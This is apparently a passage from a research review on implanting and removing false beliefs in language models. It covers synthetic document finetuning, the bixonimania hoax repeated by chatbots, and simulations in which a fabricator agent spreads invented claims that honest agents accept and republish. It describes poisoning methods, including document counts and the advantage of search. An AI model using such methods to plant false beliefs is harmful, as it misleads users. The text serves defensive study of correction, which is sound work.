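The team concludes that stronger false beliefs resist patching, but this is unclear. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the true answer's initial lead had a correlation of −0.74 with the gain from patching. Taken at face value, this means that patching produced the largest gains where the model most strongly favored the false answer, though perhaps still too little to change its answer.

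Strong training also does harm that doesn't depend on whether the text is true. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the 3-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 0.53 to between 0.37 and 0.41. Churina and colleagues attribute this to the false statements, but a control model trained in the same way on true text lost about as much, 0.15 to 0.17 by its later checkpoints. A long run of narrow, repetitive corrections about Harrowmere could do similar harm. At later stages, some models also stopped producing explanations for their answers. One still gave 25 as the answer to 5 × 6, but only repeated the equation when prompted for its reasoning.

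### Does a confident model move less?

A model might need a stronger intervention to change a belief it is almost certain of. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with two small Llama 3 models and three false claims from Wang and colleagues' collection. Two of the claims concern real things, namely how to bake a cake and whether the results of mathematical expressions depend on where one is, and the third is about MakeMake II, the invented dwarf planet. The author used a truth probe to estimate the probability each model assigned to a statement before and after SDF.

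| Implanted claim | Documents | 3B model, before → after | 8B model, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False baking instructions | 40,000 | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.09 → 0.47 |
| Discovery of MakeMake II | 60,000 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.85 → 0.94 |
| Mathematics varies by location | 80,000 | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.40 → 0.94 |

The probe already rated the invented planet as probably real before any training, so SDF had little room to raise that rating. An experimenter who looked only at the values after training would greatly overestimate the effect of those 60,000 documents.

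The post's main evidence on confidence comes from statements other than the claims themselves. For each claim, the author had a language model generate 20 statements that the claim makes more likely, 20 negations of these and 20 unrelated statements, then checked them by hand. For example, the claim that new planets keep turning up makes it more likely that schools have changed their science curricula. Among the related statements, those the model was initially most confident about, with probabilities near 0 or 1, moved more than those that started near 0.5. The lower a statement's initial probability, the more that probability tended to rise. The rank correlation between initial probability and change was −0.67 for the statements the claim supports and −0.39 for the negations.

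Some of this would happen anyway, because a probability of 0.95 can fall much further than it can rise, and any error in the first reading makes an extreme value look as if it later moved back towards the middle. But the unrelated statements showed no systematic trend, which suggests that these effects are not the whole explanation. The sets were small, and a probe reading may change without the model's answers changing.

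The result is compatible with Slocum and colleagues' finding that SDF succeeded more often with claims the model already considered likely. They measured where the belief ended up, while the LessWrong post measured how far it moved. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the unlikely baking claim moved by 0.38 and ended at 0.47, while the more likely planet claim moved by only 0.09 and ended at 0.94.

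So a model's near certainty about Harrowmere is not in itself a reason to expect a correction to fail. How the model became certain may matter more. Unlike the related statements in the post, a claim implanted by SDF has appeared in thousands of training documents.

### Do the same curves describe removal?

Implanting a false fact about a real thing replaces a true one, so Slocum and colleagues' figures are a first guess for a correction that also swaps one detail for another, such as 1921 for 1874. They are a less reliable guide to a correction that denies Harrowmere exists, because it doesn't replace Harrowmere with another university.

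There are also reasons to expect the curves to differ. Thousands of documents support an SDF belief, and the order of training may matter too. Churina and colleagues mixed true and false texts together, but a correction normally comes after the false texts and has the advantage of being more recent. The curve for prompt-conditioned SDF describes learning a general habit of accepting the tag, which has no obvious reverse.

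A developer could settle much of this by training copies of the same model on 0, 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents that treat an invented entity, Harrowmere, as real. The developer would then train copies of each of these five models on the same five amounts of documents that deny Harrowmere exists, which gives 25 combinations. The model with no documents of either kind and the models with no corrections would provide the baselines for calculating persistence.

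The learning rate, the adapter and the variety of the documents should stay the same throughout. Adding ordinary web text to the smaller sets would also keep the number of training steps equal. The share of Harrowmere documents in the mix would then rise with their number, so a few extra runs should change only the share. Writing the documents would be fairly cheap, since Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 40,000. Most of the cost would be in training, especially if the developer repeated each combination to see how much the results vary by chance.

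The main result would be the number of corrections needed to halve the belief at each level of fabrication. The figures below are invented to show three patterns that the experiment could distinguish.

| Fabricated documents | Only the number of corrections matters | The ratio of corrections to fabrications matters | The strength of the belief matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
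| 10,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 5,500 |

In the last column, the belief is nearly at full strength after 10,000 documents, so another 30,000 make it only slightly harder to remove. If the ratio of corrective to false documents matters instead, a developer would need to know roughly how many false documents the model had read, which is easy to find out in a laboratory but very hard for a hoax on the web.

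Belief rates alone might not distinguish these patterns, because they level off near 100 percent. Two models could both treat Harrowmere as real in nearly every answer, even though one needs four times as many corrections as the other. The developer can detect such a difference with the entity cloze by converting *p*(Harrowmere) to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.995 look almost the same, but their log-odds are 2.9 and 5.3.

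The developer should repeat the experiment with the founding year, where the correction can name the right answer, and with the true and false documents shuffled together instead of the false ones coming first. If shuffling makes the corrections much less effective, the sequential version worked partly because the denial came last, and its effect may weaken as the model trains on other things. The developer should also test each model on questions about real universities, to find the point at which more corrections start to do more harm than good.

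## What happens when the fabrication is on the web or in agents' memories?

Conversation, model editing and further training don't change the web pages a model searches, so the model can keep finding a fabrication there. The best-known real case is a made-up disease that reached chatbots from the web.

### The invention of bixonimania

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition that supposedly caused sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids after too much blue light from screens. She said in an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that few of her students understood where language models get their information. She wanted to show them how a passing mention of a condition could lead a chatbot to present it as an established disease.

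According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team started with two blog posts and followed them with two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) went up on 26 April and gave a prevalence of roughly 1 in 90,000. *Bixonimania* (2024) followed on 6 May and described a clinical trial.

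The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, did not exist, and neither did his employer, Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California. The team planted many other clues. In the second preprint, the trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals" and grouped them by skin types such as Q and Z, on a scale that runs from I to VI. The "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, mostly green to red. The funding came from the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". The disease's name was also a clue because, as Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* points out, the ending "-mania" belongs to psychiatry.

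Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports in *Πάσχετε από bixonimania* (2026) that on 13 April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an interesting and relatively rare condition. Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light and recommended seeing an ophthalmologist, Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen.

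Scientists repeated the claim too. A paper in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging form of periorbital melanosis, a darkening of the skin around the eyes. The journal retracted the paper after Nature contacted it, and Nature published a report on the hoax in April 2026. On 10 April, the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". The first preprint has also been taken down.

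### Did the chatbots read the claim or learn it?

Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax expecting it to enter training data through Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that many developers train on, though she also mentions that chatbots now read the web in real time. The first answers probably came too early to be the result of training. Copilot described the disease only about a month after the blog posts, and two days before the team submitted the first preprint. Developers usually stop collecting training data months before they release a model, so Copilot more likely found the blog posts through web search.

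Copilot may also have accepted the question's premise, since Smithsonian magazine reports that some of the answers came from asking about bixonimania by name. This wouldn't explain Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000, which matches the first preprint. Perplexity is built around web search and had probably retrieved the preprint or a page that copied from it.

The weights are a more plausible source for later answers. ChatGPT might still have suggested bixonimania in 2025, and by then newer models could have trained on the blog posts and preprints. Asking the same model with web search turned off would have helped to show whether its answers came from the weights or from the search, but the published accounts don't describe such a test.

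Chatbots' answers changed again around the time of Nature's report. Shortly before it, Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT said the condition was probably made up or fringe. For *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, Straight Arrow News later asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and sore eyes, and none mentioned bixonimania. When asked about it directly, all three said it was not a real disease. The symptom question was a weak test, because chatbots had rarely offered the diagnosis at the start of a conversation in 2024 either.

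About a month after Nature's report, a columnist for the Hindustan Times got a different reply from ChatGPT, which did not recognise the word as a standard medical term and suggested a typo, internet slang or a joke. That reply would be expected from a model that did not search the web and had no firm record of the disease in its weights. A model that had found Nature's report would probably have called the disease a hoax.

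By then, a search for bixonimania could turn up news reports and a Wikipedia page exposing it as a fabrication, so retrieval may explain both the false answers and the corrected ones. But developers had also replaced their 2024 models, and they may have trained the new ones on this coverage or blocked the diagnosis. The improvement therefore doesn't show that anyone removed a false belief from a model's weights.

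### Spreading a claim among agents

A simulated web lets researchers control what models read. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, built one to study how false claims spread among agents, which here are language models that exchange messages, keep notes and publish articles. They compare the result to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. They also cite a real case from 2026, when paid services posted many articles online promoting a smart wristband that does not exist. Several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice.

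The study used 540 false claims, each placing an invented entity in a larger group. One adds a singer named Sohwa to IVE, a real music group. Its results therefore bear directly on invented entities, unlike most of the evidence on SDF and knowledge editing. The researchers searched for each entity to make sure it did not exist, and dropped claims that a small model accepted without evidence. They filled the simulated web with 1,618 real background pages, none of which mentioned the invented entities.

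Most experiments had six agents. One was a fabricator, which had instructions to promote the claim, and the other five were "honest", meaning only that they had no such instructions. The fabricator first sent messages and published an article. Ten rounds followed, each with four steps:

1. Each agent searches the simulated web for the claim and sees excerpts from the top three results.
2. It weighs these against messages from its neighbours and its own notes, then accepts the claim, rejects it or declares itself uncertain. It also writes a short message to its neighbours.
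3. It rewrites its private notes, which it carries into the next round.
4. The fabricator publishes another supporting article, and so does every honest agent that has accepted the claim.

Ten models accepted between 0 and 9 percent of the claims when asked about them directly, without messages, pages or notes. After ten rounds, the honest agents accepted between 34 and 96 percent, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. Averaged over three communication patterns, acceptance was 35 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 40 percent for Claude Opus 5, 50 percent for GPT-5.5 and 88 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger models did not always accept fewer claims, as Qwen3-8B averaged 85 percent and Qwen3-32B averaged 94.5 percent.

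Plausible claims spread more widely, but the impossible ones also did well. The table gives averages for four Qwen models.

| Plausibility | Example | Accepted when asked directly | Accepted after ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Xiaomi released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan | 2.4% | 97.8% |
| Moderate | Amazon has a project called Bindweed | 1.3% | 96.0% |
| Implausible | An electronic computer is 20,000 years old | 0.4% | 83.9% |
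| Impossible | There is a largest prime number | 0.0% | 82.4% |

Harrowmere would probably count as highly plausible, since a new university contradicts very little.

An agent that chooses "accept" may only be reporting what its sources support. To check whether the claims affected other answers, Yu and colleagues asked the agents for recommendations, such as three IVE members worth following, without naming the invented entity. Qwen3-32B included the invented entity in 76 percent of its answers and Claude Opus 5 in 15 percent. This indirect test is useful, but the agents could still see the articles and their own notes, so it does not show that they would hold the belief without that material.

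The resistance of the stronger models may also depend on which model writes the fabrications. The main experiments used the same model for the fabricator and the honest agents. In the version where all agents could message each other, Claude Opus 5 accepted 47 percent of the fabricator's claims when the fabricator was also Opus 5, but only 10 percent when it was the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The 10 percent figure comes from a sample of 100 claims, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that tests with a weak fabricator can make a strong model look safer than it is.

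### How acceptance turns into evidence

Honest agents can strengthen a false claim by publishing articles about it. In one trial with GPT-5.5, an agent had to judge whether Xiaomi had released the Smart Band Rowan. In the first round, its search returned the fabricator's article and two pages about real Xiaomi wristbands. The agent was uncertain and wrote in its notes that the only article about the Rowan did not seem independently verifiable.

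In the second round, a neighbour reported that it had accepted the claim because of a source about the Rowan. The agent's search now returned three articles supporting the claim, one from the fabricator and two from honest agents that had accepted it. The agent accepted the claim too and published a fourth article. The honest agents' articles had no evidence for the Rowan beyond what the fabricator had written, although the agent seemed to have several sources.

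Something similar happened with bixonimania when the Cureus paper cited a preprint without adding any evidence that the disease existed. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more real, because the claim now also appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

But in the simulation, a claim could spread almost as far without this feedback loop. Among Qwen3-8B agents, final acceptance was 84.4 percent when honest agents published after accepting a claim and 83.1 percent when they never published, so the fabricator's own articles were enough to convince most of them. Letting honest agents publish whatever they concluded, including rejections, lowered acceptance only to 80.4 percent.

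Yu and colleagues also removed the sources of information one by one, again with Qwen3-8B.

| What the agents could use | Claims accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Web search, messages and memory | 84.4% |
| Web search and messages | 88.2% |
| Web search and memory | 86.0% |
| Messages and memory | 29.8% |
| Web search only | 85.0% |
| Messages only | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 6.6% |

Acceptance stayed high whenever the agents could search and fell sharply when they could not. One reason may be that the real background pages never mention the invented entity, so the fabricator's articles match the search best and nothing contradicts them. When Qwen3-8B saw ten search results without any earlier rounds or messages, it accepted 88 percent of the claims if one result was fabricated and at least 98 percent if five or more were. A hoax about Harrowmere has the same advantage, because nobody would have written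 a page denying that the university exists before the hoax began.

An agent that has memory but can't search or receive messages has nothing false to remember, so its acceptance rate stays close to the 4 percent that Qwen3-8B accepted when asked directly. This result therefore doesn't show that memory is harmless.

The fabricator also remained active in all of these tests, so they show which channels spread a claim but not which ones sustain it after the fabricator stops. An experiment could test this by letting the agents accept the claim, stopping the fabricator, and then deleting either the articles or the notes. Another version could delete only the fabricator's articles and leave those by honest agents. If the claim survived, the feedback loop would be sustaining it.

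### After the fabricator stops

In the persistence experiment, the team withdrew the fabricator at round 5 but left its articles online and the honest agents' notes intact. Over the next five rounds, acceptance hardly changed at any level of plausibility. For highly plausible claims, it stayed at 95.5 percent in Qwen3-8B and 73.3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. The largest change was a fall from 50.5 to 49.8 percent for implausible claims in the Llama model. Acceptance was at most 2.6 percentage points higher when the fabricator kept publishing than when it stopped.

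So ending a hoax does not correct the false beliefs it created. Yu and colleagues' withdrawal resembles Osmanovic Thunström's situation after May 2024, when the preprints stayed online for almost two years. It does not show what would have happened if the server had removed the preprints immediately, because Yu and colleagues deleted no articles.

They then used Qwen3-8B to compare two preventive measures, applied from the start, with two corrections, introduced after round 5. The fabricator stopped at round 5 in every case. The last column gives the share of claims that all five honest agents accepted.

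| Measure | Claims accepted | Accepted by all five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently and assess sources | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official source" label on the real background pages | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| One article refuting the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Notice to every honest agent that the claim is false | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The labels probably had so little effect because they marked pages that never mentioned the invented entity. An official page about Xiaomi's other wristbands does not contradict a claim about the Rowan. For the same reason, labelling real universities' websites as official may not help a model reject Harrowmere, unless one of those sites contains a complete list of universities.

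The refuting article did much better, although there were up to 30 supporting articles by then and agents had to find it by searching. It was also cautious. Another model, Mistral Small, wrote it with instructions to explain why a post's evidence did not establish the claim, but not to treat missing evidence as proof that the claim was false. An article stating outright that the entity was invented might have worked better.

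The notice was the most effective measure. It reached every agent without a search and explicitly identified the claim as false. It differed from the article in both delivery and wording, so it is unclear how much each contributed. All 540 claims were false, so the test did not measure whether a mistaken notice would have removed a true belief just as easily. This is a risk because models that accept a valid correction in a single conversation often accept a false one too.

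The notice also left many groups divided. When no measure was taken, the five agents nearly always reached the same verdict, as the small gap between the two columns indicates. After the notice, acceptance was 27.8%, and unanimous groups accounted for only 10.9 percentage points of that, so most of the remaining acceptance was in groups that disagreed. The agents that still accepted a claim kept publishing articles in its favour. Ten rounds are too few to tell whether such a group would drop the claim or return to it.

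The persistence test covered only two small models, and the comparison of measures covered only one. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 initially accepted fewer claims, but we can't infer from this how they would respond to a refutation of a claim they had accepted.

### Repeating a claim without endorsing it

An article can keep a fabrication in circulation without supporting it. For example, if a model writes that "some guides list Harrowmere University, though others do not", a later writer may repeat the name and leave out the doubt.

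Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, measured this with three questions about each article. *P* is 1 if the complete false claim appears in it, *R* is 1 if the article explicitly rejects the claim, and *E* is 1 if it explicitly endorses it. All three are otherwise 0. The main measure is

*U* = *P* · (1 − *R*)

which is 1 when the claim appears and the article does not reject it. For articles about Harrowmere, the values would be as follows.

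| Article | *P* | *R* | *E* | *U* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists only real universities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends Harrowmere | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Names Harrowmere and calls it a hoax | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports that some guides list Harrowmere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A test that counted only endorsements would treat the first and last articles as equally harmless.

The experiment used 12 facts about real things, such as the launch vehicle of a NASA spacecraft. Four current models each wrote two short articles per round for five rounds. Of the 12 items they read each time, six gave a false version of the fact and two gave the true one. From the third round, Liu split each experiment into two branches, one where the models also read their own two articles from the previous round and one where they read outside material of the same length instead.

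By the last round, the branch that reused its own articles stated the complete false claim 7.29 percentage points more often but explicitly endorsed it 8.33 points less often. Reuse had made the articles more cautious without removing the false claim. Each branch produced 96 articles in that round, two per model for each of 12 facts across four models, so the differences amount to only seven and eight articles. The effects also varied between facts and models.

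Liu then tried to correct the reused articles. In those that did not endorse the false claim, the correction replaced the false detail with vaguer wording but kept the true version and any expressions of doubt. This hardly changed how often the next articles repeated the error. An exception was a misquotation, one of the facts Liu had used to develop the method, which was repeated less often in some cases.

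The correction may have failed because half of the items the models read still contained the false version. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that acceptance barely fell when honest agents stopped publishing while the fabricator kept writing articles. In both experiments, the original source of the error remained active, so removing the copies achieved little. The copies could matter much more once the source is gone, but neither experiment tested this.

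This suggests correcting the original page first and then looking for copies. If the page is only deleted, a search for the invented entity may return nothing, leaving the model no better informed than before the hoax. A page stating that Harrowmere is a hoax gives the model something to cite. The page should name the university and call it a hoax in the same sentence, because a search engine may show the model only a short excerpt.

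### Pages, notes and weights

Agents' notes are harder to correct than web pages. Each agent in the simulation kept notes in its own words and rewrote them every round. A developer could search real agents' notes for "Harrowmere" and correct every mention, and earlier evidence on stored notes suggests this works better than taking the claim back in conversation. But the search would miss conclusions that don't include the name. For example, an agent that counted Harrowmere as a university may have noted only that the region has five universities.

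Yu and colleagues did not change the models' weights. The models accepted few of the claims before the simulation, and a fresh copy with no pages, messages or notes would accept just as few afterwards. The false beliefs depended on that material, so changing it could be enough to correct them.

Nobody can assume that a deployed chatbot's weights were free of the fabrication at the start. The model may have trained on a hoax years before someone removed the page, and copies in older web archives can still enter the training data of later models. If a chatbot stops recommending Harrowmere after a page comes down, the page was probably influencing its answers, but the weights may still contain a weaker version of the same claim.

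A developer can test for the belief in each place separately. With web search off and the notes empty, the answer can only come from the weights and the prompt. Turning on search alone then shows the effect of the web pages, and turning on the notes alone shows the effect of memory. In each setting, the developer should ask about Harrowmere both by name and indirectly, and compare the answers with those about an invented university that has never appeared online.

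The test with search turned off matters most after a successful clean-up, because an accurate page can hide a false belief that remains in the weights. In Slocum and colleagues' work, simulated search results about real things lowered the belief rate without changing the weights. A chatbot could likewise call Harrowmere a hoax whenever it finds the right page, and go back to describing the university's courses when the search fails.
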